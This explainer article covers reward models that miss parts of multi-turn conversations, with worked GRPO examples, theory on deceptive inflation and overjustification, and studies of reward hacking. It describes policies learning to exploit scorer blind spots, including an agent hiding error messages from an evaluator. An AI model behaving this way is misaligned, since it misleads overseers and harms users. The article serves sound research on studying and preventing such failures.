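# Exploitation of context-limited reward models in multi-turn reinforcement learning

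## What does it mean for a reward model to see too little of a conversation?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the main methods for turning a language model into a chat assistant. The model writes replies, a scorer rates them, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-rated replies more likely. The scorer is usually another model, called a reward model, because people cannot rate replies fast enough for training. The reward model may receive only part of the conversation, or receive all of it and use it poorly. It can then give a high score to a reply that conflicts with something the user said ten messages earlier, and repeated updates may make such replies more common.

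The *policy* is the language model in training, which writes the assistant's replies. The *reward model*, which scores those replies, may be a network built for scoring or a general-purpose language model with grading instructions (an "LLM judge"). A reward model is *context-limited* if it does not receive, or does not effectively use, the part of the conversation needed to judge a reply. *Unread history* is the part of a conversation that has no effect on the score.

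### The training loop

Suppose a user writes "no nuts" in turn 1, then asks for one recipe after another, and in turn 12 wants a quick dessert. The policy's input at that point is the whole history, which Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, write as

$$s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t),$$

where each $x$ is a user message and each $a$ an assistant reply. The policy samples a reply to this history and the reward model scores it. One such sample, whether a single reply or a whole conversation, is a *rollout*.

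A purpose-built reward model learns its scores from comparisons. Annotators look at two replies to the same history and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and still supplies the training loss for reward models such as the one in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), converts two scores into the probability that reply $y_w$ beats reply $y_l$ given the history $x$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

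Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the annotators' choices probable. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, and both replies share the same history, so the history matters only where it changes which reply is better. If the better reply can usually be recognized from its tone or detail alone, a scorer can predict most of the annotators' choices without using the history.

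The scores then have to become an update. A widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes $G$ replies to the same history and each reply's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean score:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Common versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of an advantage and never its sign. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Here are four desserts with invented scores, first from a scorer that receives only the last exchange and then from one that uses all twelve turns:

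| Reply at turn 12 | Score, last exchange only | Advantage | Score, all twelve turns | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond cake | 8 | +1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Hazelnut mousse | 8 | +1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Baked apples | 6 | −1 | 6 | +2.5 |
| Fruit salad | 6 | −1 | 6 | +2.5 |

The policy had "no nuts" in its input in both cases. Changing only the scorer's input changed the direction of the update.

In *single-turn RL*, the policy writes one reply to a fixed history, as in the table, and the score applies to that reply. In *multi-turn RL*, it writes several replies in one conversation, so something must supply the user's replies. Jiang and colleagues point out that real users are rarely available during training, so developers need a simulated user, which is hard to build and validate. They avoid the simulator by fitting a model to logged conversations to predict how well the rest of a conversation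 will go after a given reply. They then use that prediction as the reward in ordinary single-turn GRPO.

Their method illustrates that the number of turns the policy writes and the amount of conversation the scorer uses are separate choices. A scorer can use the full history in single-turn RL or rate each exchange in isolation in multi-turn RL.

### Four ways to miss turn 1

The most direct limit is a cut in the input. Long conversations cost money to score and may exceed what the scorer can accept, so the developer passes on only a window. If the window holds the last ten turns, "no nuts" is gone by turn 12, and the scorer has no reason to mark down an almond cake for containing nuts. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses a similar limit in training video-editing agents. The judge reviews the work in blocks of ten assistant turns and receives a bounded selection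 of what came before, while the policy is not subject to these limits. As a safeguard, a note marks the omitted material as missing, and the judge may abstain, in which case its vote is left out of the average.

Which parts of a conversation are cut depends on the truncation rule. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a scorer to diagnose failed agents, not as a training reward. The scorer's input is limited to 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and it drops the oldest steps first but always keeps the task description. Under that rule, a "no nuts" in the task description would survive, while one that the user added in turn 3 would be among the first things dropped.

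A scorer can also rate each turn alone, seeing only the reply and the user's latest message. For the dessert request, this has the same effect as a very short window, but it is a deliberate choice of what to measure, and evaluators often make it. *SKG-Eval* (2026) prints a turn-only judge prompt and a history-aware one. With the first, the judge checks whether the response "fully and correctly addresses the prompt"; with the second, it gives its lowest grade only to replies that are irrelevant, wrong or in contradiction with the conversation. For one of its benchmarks, *Raincheck* (2026) goes further and instructs the judge not to penalize earlier answers that it has not received, so a judge following these instructions would not mark down an almond cake.

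Turn-only scoring may lose little on average. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a judge rated mental-health conversations one exchange at a time, and the averages closely tracked its ratings of whole conversations. The study still rightly lists the missing context as a limitation, because a good average can hide one harmful reply. If a user is allergic to almonds, eleven good recipes and one for almond cake can still average out to a good score, even though the cake could make the user ill.

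All three of those judges are used for evaluation. They show that turn-only scoring is ordinary practice, but not how often it is used as a training reward.

Other scorers use only the end of the conversation. The reward may depend on the last reply, or on an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved complaint. In the outcome-driven setup that Jiang and colleagues describe, the reward is zero until the outcome arrives. Suppose the policy suggests the almond cake at turn 7, despite the user's earlier "no nuts", and the conversation ends at turn 12 with baked apples and a thank-you. A reward based on the last reply would not penalize the cake. A reward based on the outcome might, because a user who noticed the almonds could have complained or left, and the outcome would then reflect a mistake the scorer never saw. This works only if the user remembers the restriction, and a simulated user that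 has lost track of it will thank the policy for the cake.

Finally, the scorer may receive all twelve turns but use them poorly. Its input includes "no nuts", yet it still gives the almond cake an 8. This kind of limit is harder to spot because it isn't visible in the training code, so a developer who has passed the full conversation to the scorer could reasonably believe the problem is solved.

### Scorers that have the text and use it badly

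Dou, Chen and colleagues give the most direct evidence for this last failure in *Lost in the Context* (ACL 2025). They trained a standard reward model, based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on a public set of human preferences about dialogues, then deleted the context from the beginning onward. The model picked the human-preferred reply 72.0% of the time with the full context, 71.9% with half of it deleted, and 68.5% with 90% deleted. Accuracy fell to 61.8% only when 97% was deleted, and guessing would have scored 50%.

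Those numbers could mean that the model neglects context it needs, or that most of these comparisons can be judged without it. The researchers' analysis gives some support to the second reading, because the passages relevant to judging a reply tend to be near the end of the context, which was deleted last. Even then, there is a problem with training on such data. The reward model gets little practice at using turn 1, and the Bradley–Terry loss allows it to ignore that turn.

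A smaller test separates the two readings better. The researchers took replies that had earned high scores and edited the context by hand so that the replies no longer fit. The scores stayed high, and in one illustrated case the score rose from 2.87 to 2.95. This result matches the almond cake example almost exactly, though the test covered only a handful of selected cases.

The paper also measures attention, the weights with which a model draws on different parts of its input. Depending on the layer, the context received roughly 5% to 22% of the total and the reply 6% to 20%, with most of the remainder on formatting markers. Those figures do not establish that the reply counts for more than the context, and the deletions and edits support the argument better. Still, adding a training term that rewards attention to the relevant passages raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data slightly,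 from 58.8% to 60.7%. Policies trained against the modified scorer also beat policies trained against the standard one, for example by 38% to 22% on helpfulness prompts, with the rest ties. All these results come from one model family at one size.

Long contexts are a separate difficulty for reward models. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a test of 1,900 items with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. In 1,000 items the judge picks the better of two answers, and in the other 900 it ranks two to four answers. The tasks include question answering, summarization, citation and code, and the worse answers often come from a model that was missing part of the source text. In a preliminary experiment with four judges, the best was almost perfect on questions about a single document of under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, which is chance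 level.

The benchmark's fuller results are less dramatic. Llama-3.3-70B, one of those four judges, chose correctly in 74.9% of pairs at 4,000 tokens but only 36.5% at 128,000. Over the same range, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 61.4% to 80.8%. Some judges scored exactly zero on long inputs because they had stopped producing usable verdicts. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the below-chance performance to such format failures, though they also found verdicts that ignored the context and explanations that contradicted the verdict. A scorer that returns no verdict is a nuisance in training, but that is a different problem from a scorer that confidently prefers the wrong answer.

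Some newer judges handle long text better, but they cost more. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reran 243 of the benchmark's pairs in late 2026. GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning got 81% right overall and at least 72% in every length band up to 64,000 tokens. A four-billion-parameter judge matched the large models at 4,000 tokens with 78%, but it scored almost twenty points lower by 8,000 tokens and got only 44% right on the nine longest items that it could accept. Two judges with 32,000-token windows rejected most inputs at or above that length. How well a reward model uses long text therefore depends on the model, and RL favors small, cheap judges because it calls them thousands of times per batch.

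Long-RewardBench consists mostly of documents, and a long document with one question is a poor substitute for a twelve-turn conversation about cooking. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It uses generated pairs of conversations about a reference text, with one flaw planted in one of the two, such as a violation of an instruction from an early turn or a contradiction of an earlier answer. A judge earned credit only if it identified the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The 21 judges' scores spanned nearly 1,200 points on the Elo scale used in chess, a very wide range, and the weakest judges tended to label everything as evasion. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), several judges scored below chance on agent transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens.

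### Exploitation, neglect and older failures

A reward model's limited context is a flaw in the scorer and does not by itself show that the policy learns anything bad. *Exploitation* occurs when training increases a behavior because the reward model scores it well, although a judge with the full history would score it badly. Establishing exploitation requires showing that the training score rises, that the full-history score falls, and that the behavior becomes more common because of the reward.

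*Full-history evaluation* means scoring by people, programs or a separate model that use the whole conversation and supply no training reward. The evaluator is kept separate because a policy that has learned to score well with one judge will keep doing so at test time. *MEMENTO* (2026), a method for training agents on long material, uses one model as the training judge and a larger one for evaluation for this reason, after early runs produced frequent reward hacking (high scores without the intended quality). Changing the judge is only a partial remedy here, because if both judges receive only the last exchange, neither can detect a conflict with earlier turns.

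The causal requirement matters most, because a training score can rise while a full-history evaluation falls without any exploitation. Suppose that desserts with and without nuts earn the same score on average. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that, in GRPO, a judge score that is constant within a group contributes nothing to the ranking of that group's rollouts. The reward would then neither encourage nor discourage adding nuts. The policy's desserts may improve in every way that the scorer can register, while the policy gradually stops checking turn 1 as a side effect of other changes to the weights. This is *neglect*, the loss of a good behavior that the reward neither supports nor punishes. In the table above, by contrast, the nut desserts had positive advantages, so more training would bring more nuts.

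The policy may also have made errors like the almond cake before training. Existing models lose track of constraints as turns accumulate. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B fell from 72% accuracy at turn one to 6% at turn ten under one of the methods tested. If a policy violates "no nuts" in a third of conversations both before and after training, the reward did not create the problem. Only an increase over the starting model's rate could count as exploitation, and even an increase might be neglect.

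## Why would training push a policy to misbehave where the reward model does not look?

A reward model can respond only to the text that affects its score. Let $h$ be the full history, $y$ the policy's reply, and $O(h,y)$ the part of the conversation that affects the score. For a scorer with a ten-turn window, $O(h,y)$ contains the last ten turns and the reply. For a scorer that receives everything but ignores turn 1, it contains everything except turn 1. The reward is then

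$$r(h,y) = f\big(O(h,y)\big),$$

whereas the quality of the reply, $q(h,y)$, depends on the whole history. Training raises the average of $r$, and $q$ appears nowhere in the update.

### Two cases from one gradient

Take a single history with an early constraint, and sort the policy's possible replies into those that keep the constraint and those that break it. Let $r_K$ and $r_B$ be the average rewards of the two groups, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy breaks the constraint. The expected reward is $J = (1-p)\,r_K + p\,r_B$. If one parameter $\theta$ controls $p$ through the logistic function, $p = \sigma(\theta)$, then

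$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_B - r_K).$$

A real policy has billions of parameters, but the gap $r_B - r_K$ still determines which group becomes more common. If the gap is zero, the reward favors neither group, and the result is neglect. If the gap is positive, training makes violations more common, which is exploitation because the user is worse off. The gap can also be negative by luck, for instance if the scorer gives higher scores to short ingredient lists and nuts make them longer. The harm to the user, however large, does not affect the gap. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero if the policy never breaks the constraint, so a violation has to occur before the reward can reinforce it.

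An exact tie is easiest to produce in multi-turn RL. Two rollouts can share their last ten turns word for word and differ only in turn 2, where one contains a wrong answer. A scorer with a ten-turn window then receives identical inputs. In single-turn RL the scorer always receives the reply, so it can distinguish an almond cake from baked apples. The user's restriction gives it no basis for scoring one above the other, but any other preference it has will break the tie, so pure neglect is somewhat idealized here. The outcome depends on whether those other preferences happen to favor violations.

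There is a general reason to expect that they sometimes will. A constraint shrinks the set of acceptable replies, and the best score over all replies is at least as high as the best score over a subset:

$$\max_{y} f\big(O(h,y)\big) \;\ge\; \max_{y \text{ keeps the constraint}} f\big(O(h,y)\big).$$

If the reward model can't see a constraint, following it does not in itself raise a reply's score, so a fully optimized policy will break the constraint whenever all the top-scoring replies violate it. "No nuts" excludes few desserts, so the top-scoring suggestion may well be one that complies, such as a fruit tart, but "Answer in under fifty words" excludes most of the replies that would score highly under a reward model that favors detail. If this reasoning is right, exploitation should be most common for constraints that rule out the highest-scoring replies.

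### Eight desserts

Suppose the policy samples eight replies to the dessert request at turn 12, and two of them contain nuts. A scorer with a short window gives 0.70 to each compliant recipe and 0.80 to each nut recipe, perhaps because nuts make a dessert sound richer. The group mean is $(6 \times 0.70 + 2 \times 0.80)/8 = 0.725$. The table compares this scorer with one that uses the full history and with a windowed scorer whose scores don't depend on whether a recipe contains nuts. All the scores are invented.

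| Scorer | Six compliant replies | Two nut replies | Mean | Advantage, compliant | Advantage, nuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed, favors nuts | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.725 | −0.025 | +0.075 |
| Full history | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.575 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Windowed, indifferent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier example of the four desserts, the windowed and full-history scorers push the policy in opposite directions. The full-history scorer pushes five times as strongly because its gap between the groups is 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the windowed scorer.

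That difference in strength disappears in the versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation. The windowed scorer's advantages become −0.58 and +1.73, and the full-history scorer's become +0.58 and −1.73. A slight preference for nuts now produces advantages as large as those from a severe penalty. Even a gap of 0.01 would give the same numbers if nothing else varied within the group. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the effect of a small preference, but a developer still cannot assume that a weak bias in the scorer will have a weak effect.

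The indifferent scorer's advantages vanish, so this group teaches the policy nothing about nuts.

### When the gradient cancels

The neglect case is an instance of a more general result. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, train a language model to reason about which words could plausibly come next in a text. The policy reads a context $C$ and writes a passage of reasoning $\tau$, and a second model, which training leaves unchanged, supplies the reward. The paper analyzes what would happen if that scorer received the context along with the reasoning, and its reward were the log-probability it gave to the true next word $Y$. An ideal scorer could predict $Y$ from the context alone, because the policy derived its reasoning from that same context. The reward would then be some constant $c$ whatever the policy wrote, and the expected gradient would be

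$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau \mid C)\; c\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau \mid C) \;=\; c\,\nabla \sum_\tau \pi(\tau \mid C) \;=\; c\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

Here $\pi(\tau \mid C)$ is the probability that the policy writes $\tau$ given $C$. These probabilities sum to 1, so a constant reward cannot favor one passage over another. Shen and colleagues call this a reward bypass.

The same algebra applies to anything the score does not depend on, including whether the policy respects a constraint the scorer did not read. But the bypass in *BOW* arises because the scorer has the context and can ignore the policy's reasoning, whereas a context-limited scorer lacks the context or fails to use it. The theorem therefore supports the zero-gradient step of the argument, but it is not evidence that limited context does harm.

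A companion theorem covers a case closer to a conversation, in which the policy writes its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. The gradient has one term for the answer and one for the reasoning, and the reasoning is reinforced only through its effect on the answer's expected reward. If the answer stops depending on the reasoning, the reasoning term vanishes, but the answers can still improve. The reasoning may then become what Shen and colleagues call "a decorative byproduct".

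Now put the earlier replies in place of the reasoning and the last reply in place of the answer. The almond cake at turn 7, which a reward on the last reply misses, then earns or loses credit only through its effect on turn 12. (Some methods, such as MONA, deliberately stop later rewards from shaping earlier steps.)

### How guesses about missing information enter the reward

So far the scoring function $f$ has simply been there. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what function a reward model learns when the people who supply its training comparisons observe only part of what happened. Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human choices between pairs of trajectories train the reward model. The evaluator receives an observation $o$ instead of the full sequence of events $s$, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what took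 place, and compares expected values:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s) - \sum_s B(s \mid o')\,G(s)\Big]\Big).$$

$G(s)$ is the true value of the events, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the evaluator picks the option with the higher estimate. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with estimates in place of known values.

Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had observed everything. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation $O(s)$, then with unlimited comparisons the learned reward is, up to a constant,

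$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

Training pushes the policy to maximize the value that the evaluator would guess, so it maximizes how good its conduct appears. Lang and colleagues note that direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

In the dessert example, the evaluator's belief about whether the user ruled out nuts earlier determines which recipe scores higher. Suppose a nut recipe is worth 0.80 to a user with no restriction and 0.20 to a user who has ruled nuts out. If the evaluator assigns probability $b$ to an earlier restriction, the nut recipe's expected value is $0.80 - 0.60b$. This exceeds the compliant recipe's 0.70 whenever $b$ is below one in six. At $b = 0.05$, for example, the nut recipe gets 0.77. An instruction to disregard missing material, like the one given to the judge in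 *Raincheck*, in effect pushes $b$ toward zero.

A low $b$ may even be accurate when training starts. Suppose 20% of users rule out nuts and the policy respects this. Then every nut recipe the evaluator sees went to a user who allows nuts, so $b = 0$ is correct. If the policy later offers nuts to everyone, the correct $b$ becomes 0.20 and the estimate should drop to 0.68, below that of a compliant recipe. A frozen reward model will keep giving 0.80, because it learned from comparisons in which the policy respected the restriction. Lang and colleagues show that the average gap between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ over a policy's behavior is zero if the evaluator knows exactly which policy is acting and reasons perfectly, a case they call unrealistic.

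### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate two kinds of error in the evaluator's estimate:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

Let $E^+$ be the evaluator's overestimation and $E^-$ its underestimation, with averages $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ under a policy. Let $J$ be the policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value. Compared with a reference policy, a policy exhibits *deceptive inflation* if both $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher, meaning it looks better and the evaluator overrates it more. It exhibits *overjustification* if both $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are lower, meaning the evaluator underrates it less but its true performance is worse.

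Their main theorem takes a truly optimal policy as the reference and compares it with a policy that is optimal for $G_{\text{obs}}$, where neither is optimal by the other's standard. It concludes that the policy optimal for $G_{\text{obs}}$ must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The reason fits in a line, because the definitions imply

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

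The policy that is optimal for $G_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the reference, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, so this policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the reference.

In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics drivers and then attempts to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The outcome is worth 11 if both installations work, 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, and −4 if CUDA fails and the error appears in the log. The agent can also discard error messages by adding a snippet to the command. With the snippet, a failed CUDA installation produces the same log as stopping after the drivers. A hidden failure is worth $-4 - r$, where $r$ is a penalty for the concealment.

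An evaluator with only the drivers in the log gives some probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure, so the log's estimated value is $1 - p_H(5 + r)$. That is better than the −4 for an honest error message whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 5$, honesty earns more reward only if the evaluator assigns a probability of at least 50% to a hidden failure. If attempting the installation is worthwhile at all, an evaluator below that threshold trains the agent to hide its errors. In simulations with a synthetic evaluator, the agent's behavior switched exactly where the formula predicts. These simulations only check the arithmetic, because the environment has seven states and the researchers computed the best policy directly, so no language model had to discover that hiding errors works.

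Designers might correct for this by modeling the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where ordinary RLHF had produced a suboptimal policy. The correction found the optimal policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The remaining problem is ambiguity. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so designers can't learn from any amount of feedback how the evaluator would value the two separately.

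### Making compliance visible

The overjustification example also involves a log. Installing NumPy, a Python library, prints nothing on success, so the log looks the same as if the policy had not tried. A "verbose" option prints proof of success, but it also produces a long log that the user does not want. If the installation works 90% of the time and the unwanted text carries a 1-point penalty, RLHF selects the verbose option whenever the evaluator thinks there is less than a 70% chance that an empty log means success.

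Lang and colleagues do not discuss conversations, but their concept of overjustification suggests an explanation for needless reminders. A reply that begins "no nuts, as you asked at the start" repeats the request from turn 1 where the scorer can see it. Suppose a plain nut-free recipe is worth 0.70 to the user, but the scorer gives it 0.62 because it might conflict with something earlier. Adding the reminder raises the score to 0.68. It also lowers the reply's value to the user to 0.68, because they have read the same line in every reply since turn 2. This is overjustification because the reminder reduces underestimation from 0.08 to zero while lowering the true value. A reminder that helps the user would not qualify, because it would not lower the true value.

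This mapping is an inference, and it holds only if the scorer marks replies down for what might be missing, since otherwise a reminder would not raise the score. Dropped constraints would then result from the scorer making too little allowance for unread history, and needless reminders from it making too much.

The training setup in *BOW* offers some support for this. In the training that Shen and colleagues ran, the main reward came from a scorer that received the reasoning but never the context. Information from the context could raise that reward only if the policy wrote it into the reasoning. The researchers intended this, and their prompt asked for self-contained reasoning. In a chat, the same pressure could fill replies with restated instructions. A windowed scorer also cannot check a restated instruction against turn 1, so a false one might earn just as much.

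### When every quality costs something

The examples above involve one constraint and one choice. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider what happens in the long run when an objective leaves out some of what people value. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and true utility increases with each of them. The agent's proxy objective includes only $J < L$ attributes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and all of them share a resource limit, so increasing any attribute always uses up resources. The model also assumes complete optimization, so the agent reaches the proxy's highest attainable value.

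Under these assumptions, if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have converged.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below 0, so utility starts at 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

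A second theorem shows that utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first, a compactness condition, is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this second result is weaker than it sounds. In Neth's example, there are two attributes with a minimum of zero, and the proxy includes only one of them. Optimization ends at a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss from a starting point of $(3,3)$, with utility 6, but a gain from $(2,2)$, with utility 4. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things get. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recorded a concern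 about how far the results apply to real settings.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the proxy omits starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This version is more useful for conversations. The condition holds if the starting model usually respects a user's allergy and no improvement in the recipes could make up for ignoring it, but it may not hold if the user only mildly dislikes walnuts.

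The resource assumption holds in only some conversations. A policy gives up almost nothing by leaving almonds out of a recipe. It does face a trade-off when the constraint excludes high-scoring replies, or when a length limit forces it to choose between detail the reward model can see and consistency with earlier turns.

Complete optimization is also unlikely, because training stops at some point and standard GRPO subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ in the choice formula), the best policy under it multiplies the starting odds of a violation by $e^{(r_B - r_K)/\beta}$. With the 0.10 reward gap in the dessert example and violations in a quarter of replies at the start, violations would rise to about 48% with a penalty strength of 0.1 and to 98% with a strength of 0.02. Some developers now omit the penalty, as Shen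 and colleagues did.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a milder result, in which omitted qualities need not fall to their minimum. It models the policy as dividing limited effort among several qualities. A quality that the evaluator covers gets the weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$, where $w_i$ is the quality's true importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ is the extent to which the reward, rather than the true goal, drives behavior. A quality that the evaluator does not cover keeps only $(1-\lambda)w_i$, so it never gets more than its ideal share of effort and usually gets less. For example, suppose two qualities are equally important, the evaluator covers only one, and each quality is proportional to the square root of the effort spent on it. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the uncovered quality gets 20% of the effort instead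 of 50%.

They add that the loss shrinks when the same effort serves both kinds of quality. Such overlap seems likely in conversations. When a user asks for "something like the second recipe", the policy has to draw on the early turns, which may also lead it to follow the user's earlier "no nuts" instruction.

An evaluator that returns a single overall score can still cover several qualities. In Wang and Huang's model, a weighted sum of all the qualities is a single number, and if its weights match the true ones, the policy divides its effort ideally. Their claim that a single-score evaluator covers only one dimension, whatever its input, would undercut the case for full-history scoring, but it doesn't follow from their model. The full-history scorer in the dessert table returned one number per reply and still reversed the update.

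### From an incentive to a behavior

These results describe which behavior a reward favors, or what unlimited optimization would eventually produce. They do not show that a real policy will find the flaw, and there are reasons it might not.

Training may not push the policy to misbehave outside the scorer's window if most constraints fall inside it. Suppose that 80% of the constraints in training fall inside the window, where a violation lowers the reward by 0.50, and 20% fall outside, where a violation raises it by 0.10. If the policy treats all constraints alike, a violation changes the reward by an average of $0.8 \times (-0.50) + 0.2 \times 0.10 = -0.38$, so training teaches the policy to keep them. To exploit the window, the policy has to learn to treat old constraints differently from recent ones. It could learn this because it has the full history, but the theorems don't show how quickly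 it would, or whether it would at all.

The reward model might also be better than its training data. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) confirms that ordinary RLHF, interpreted literally, infers the observation-based value $G_{\text{obs}}$. It also cites work on weak-to-strong generalization, which relies on a model's built-in tendencies to guide learning toward the true value instead. A reward model that receives whole conversations could, in principle, learn to enforce early constraints even if its annotators skimmed them.

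The results do not imply that the policy intends to deceive. Lang and colleagues define deception in terms of the systematic creation of false beliefs, and they measure it by its effect on the evaluator's estimates. The gradient for the nut recipes is the same whether or not the policy represents the scorer.

Other evidence is needed to show that the policy acts with intention, or something like it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested models with planted beliefs about what their grader rewarded. In one version, the model believed that the grader rewarded task completion while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other the roles were reversed. Early in RL, the belief had little effect on how often the model broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. Late in RL, it had a much larger effect on both tasks, and promise-breaking fell to 9%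 when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is evidence that RL can make behavior depend on beliefs about the grader, but it does not establish that a policy which drops an old constraint has any belief about how far back its scorer reads.

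## Do policies learn to drop early constraints or contradict earlier answers?

If the incentive argument is right, training a policy against a reward model that misses the early turns should make the policy violate early constraints more often, and the increase should appear mainly among constraints that the reward model misses. The same should hold for contradictions of earlier answers, which are also part of the history. Early Llama 2 chat models tended to forget an opening instruction after a few turns, but forgetting alone does not show that a reward caused it.

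### Omission and residue

Constraints also change during a conversation. A user who asked for quantities in grams may switch to cups, or may no longer want a wine pairing after each recipe. Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, treats each instruction as an object that records what it requires, who gave it, in which turn, how long it applies, and its status. An instruction can be active, superseded, revoked, expired, dormant (its condition does not currently hold) or in conflict with a higher-ranking instruction. For example, "Use ounces, just this once" suspends the request for cups for one turn, while "Forget about the cups" ends it permanently.

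The instructions given by turn $t$ therefore fall into a set $A_t$ still in force and a set $I_t$ that have lapsed. An *omission* error violates an instruction in $A_t$, and a *residue* error still follows one in $I_t$. Suggesting almond cake to a user who said "no nuts" is an omission error. Adding a wine pairing after the user has asked for no more of them is a residue error, which a test that only checks the active instructions will miss.

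Yang's method, StateIF, uses simulated dialogues of 30 turns. One model plays the user and keeps changing the instructions, a second maintains the list of statuses, and a third answers. Each turn becomes a separate training example with its own snapshot of the list, and 12,900 examples survive the quality filters. The policy first learns by imitation to write out the current state of the instructions before it answers. GRPO follows, with a reward for each reply $a$ that centers on

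$$R(a) = S(a) - \lambda\,L(a).$$

Here $S(a)$ is a weighted average of the reply's scores for following each active instruction, which a program or an LLM grader assigns on a scale from 0 to 1. $L(a)$ is the weighted share of lapsed instructions that the reply still follows, meaning it scores at least 0.75 on them, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for this residue. $L(a)$ excludes lapsed instructions if following them wouldn't show that the policy is still obeying them. For example, if the user withdraws "no nuts", a fruit tart doesn't show that the policy is still avoiding nuts.

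Suppose that at turn 12 "no nuts" and "use cups" are active, while the requests for grams and wine pairings have lapsed. An almond cake recipe that uses cups and includes a wine pairing satisfies one of the two active instructions and one of the two lapsed ones. With equal weights and $\lambda = 0.2$, it earns $0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, while a nut-free recipe that uses cups and has no wine pairing earns 1. If the scorer's window began at turn 3, "no nuts" would drop out of the formula, and an almond cake recipe that uses cups and has no wine pairing would also earn 1.

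This is single-turn RL, but the reward covers instructions from every turn. Yang trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on five public benchmarks, with nine metrics in total. One benchmark was *SEQUOR* (2026), which counts a turn as correct only if the reply satisfies every constraint active at that point. The table shows the gains over the starting models in percentage points and how far accuracy on *SEQUOR* fell over 30 turns.

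| Model size | Gain, all metrics | Gain, multi-turn | Gain, single-turn | Fall over 30 turns, starting model | Fall over 30 turns, StateIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 8B | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| 32B | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 32.5 | 3.0 |

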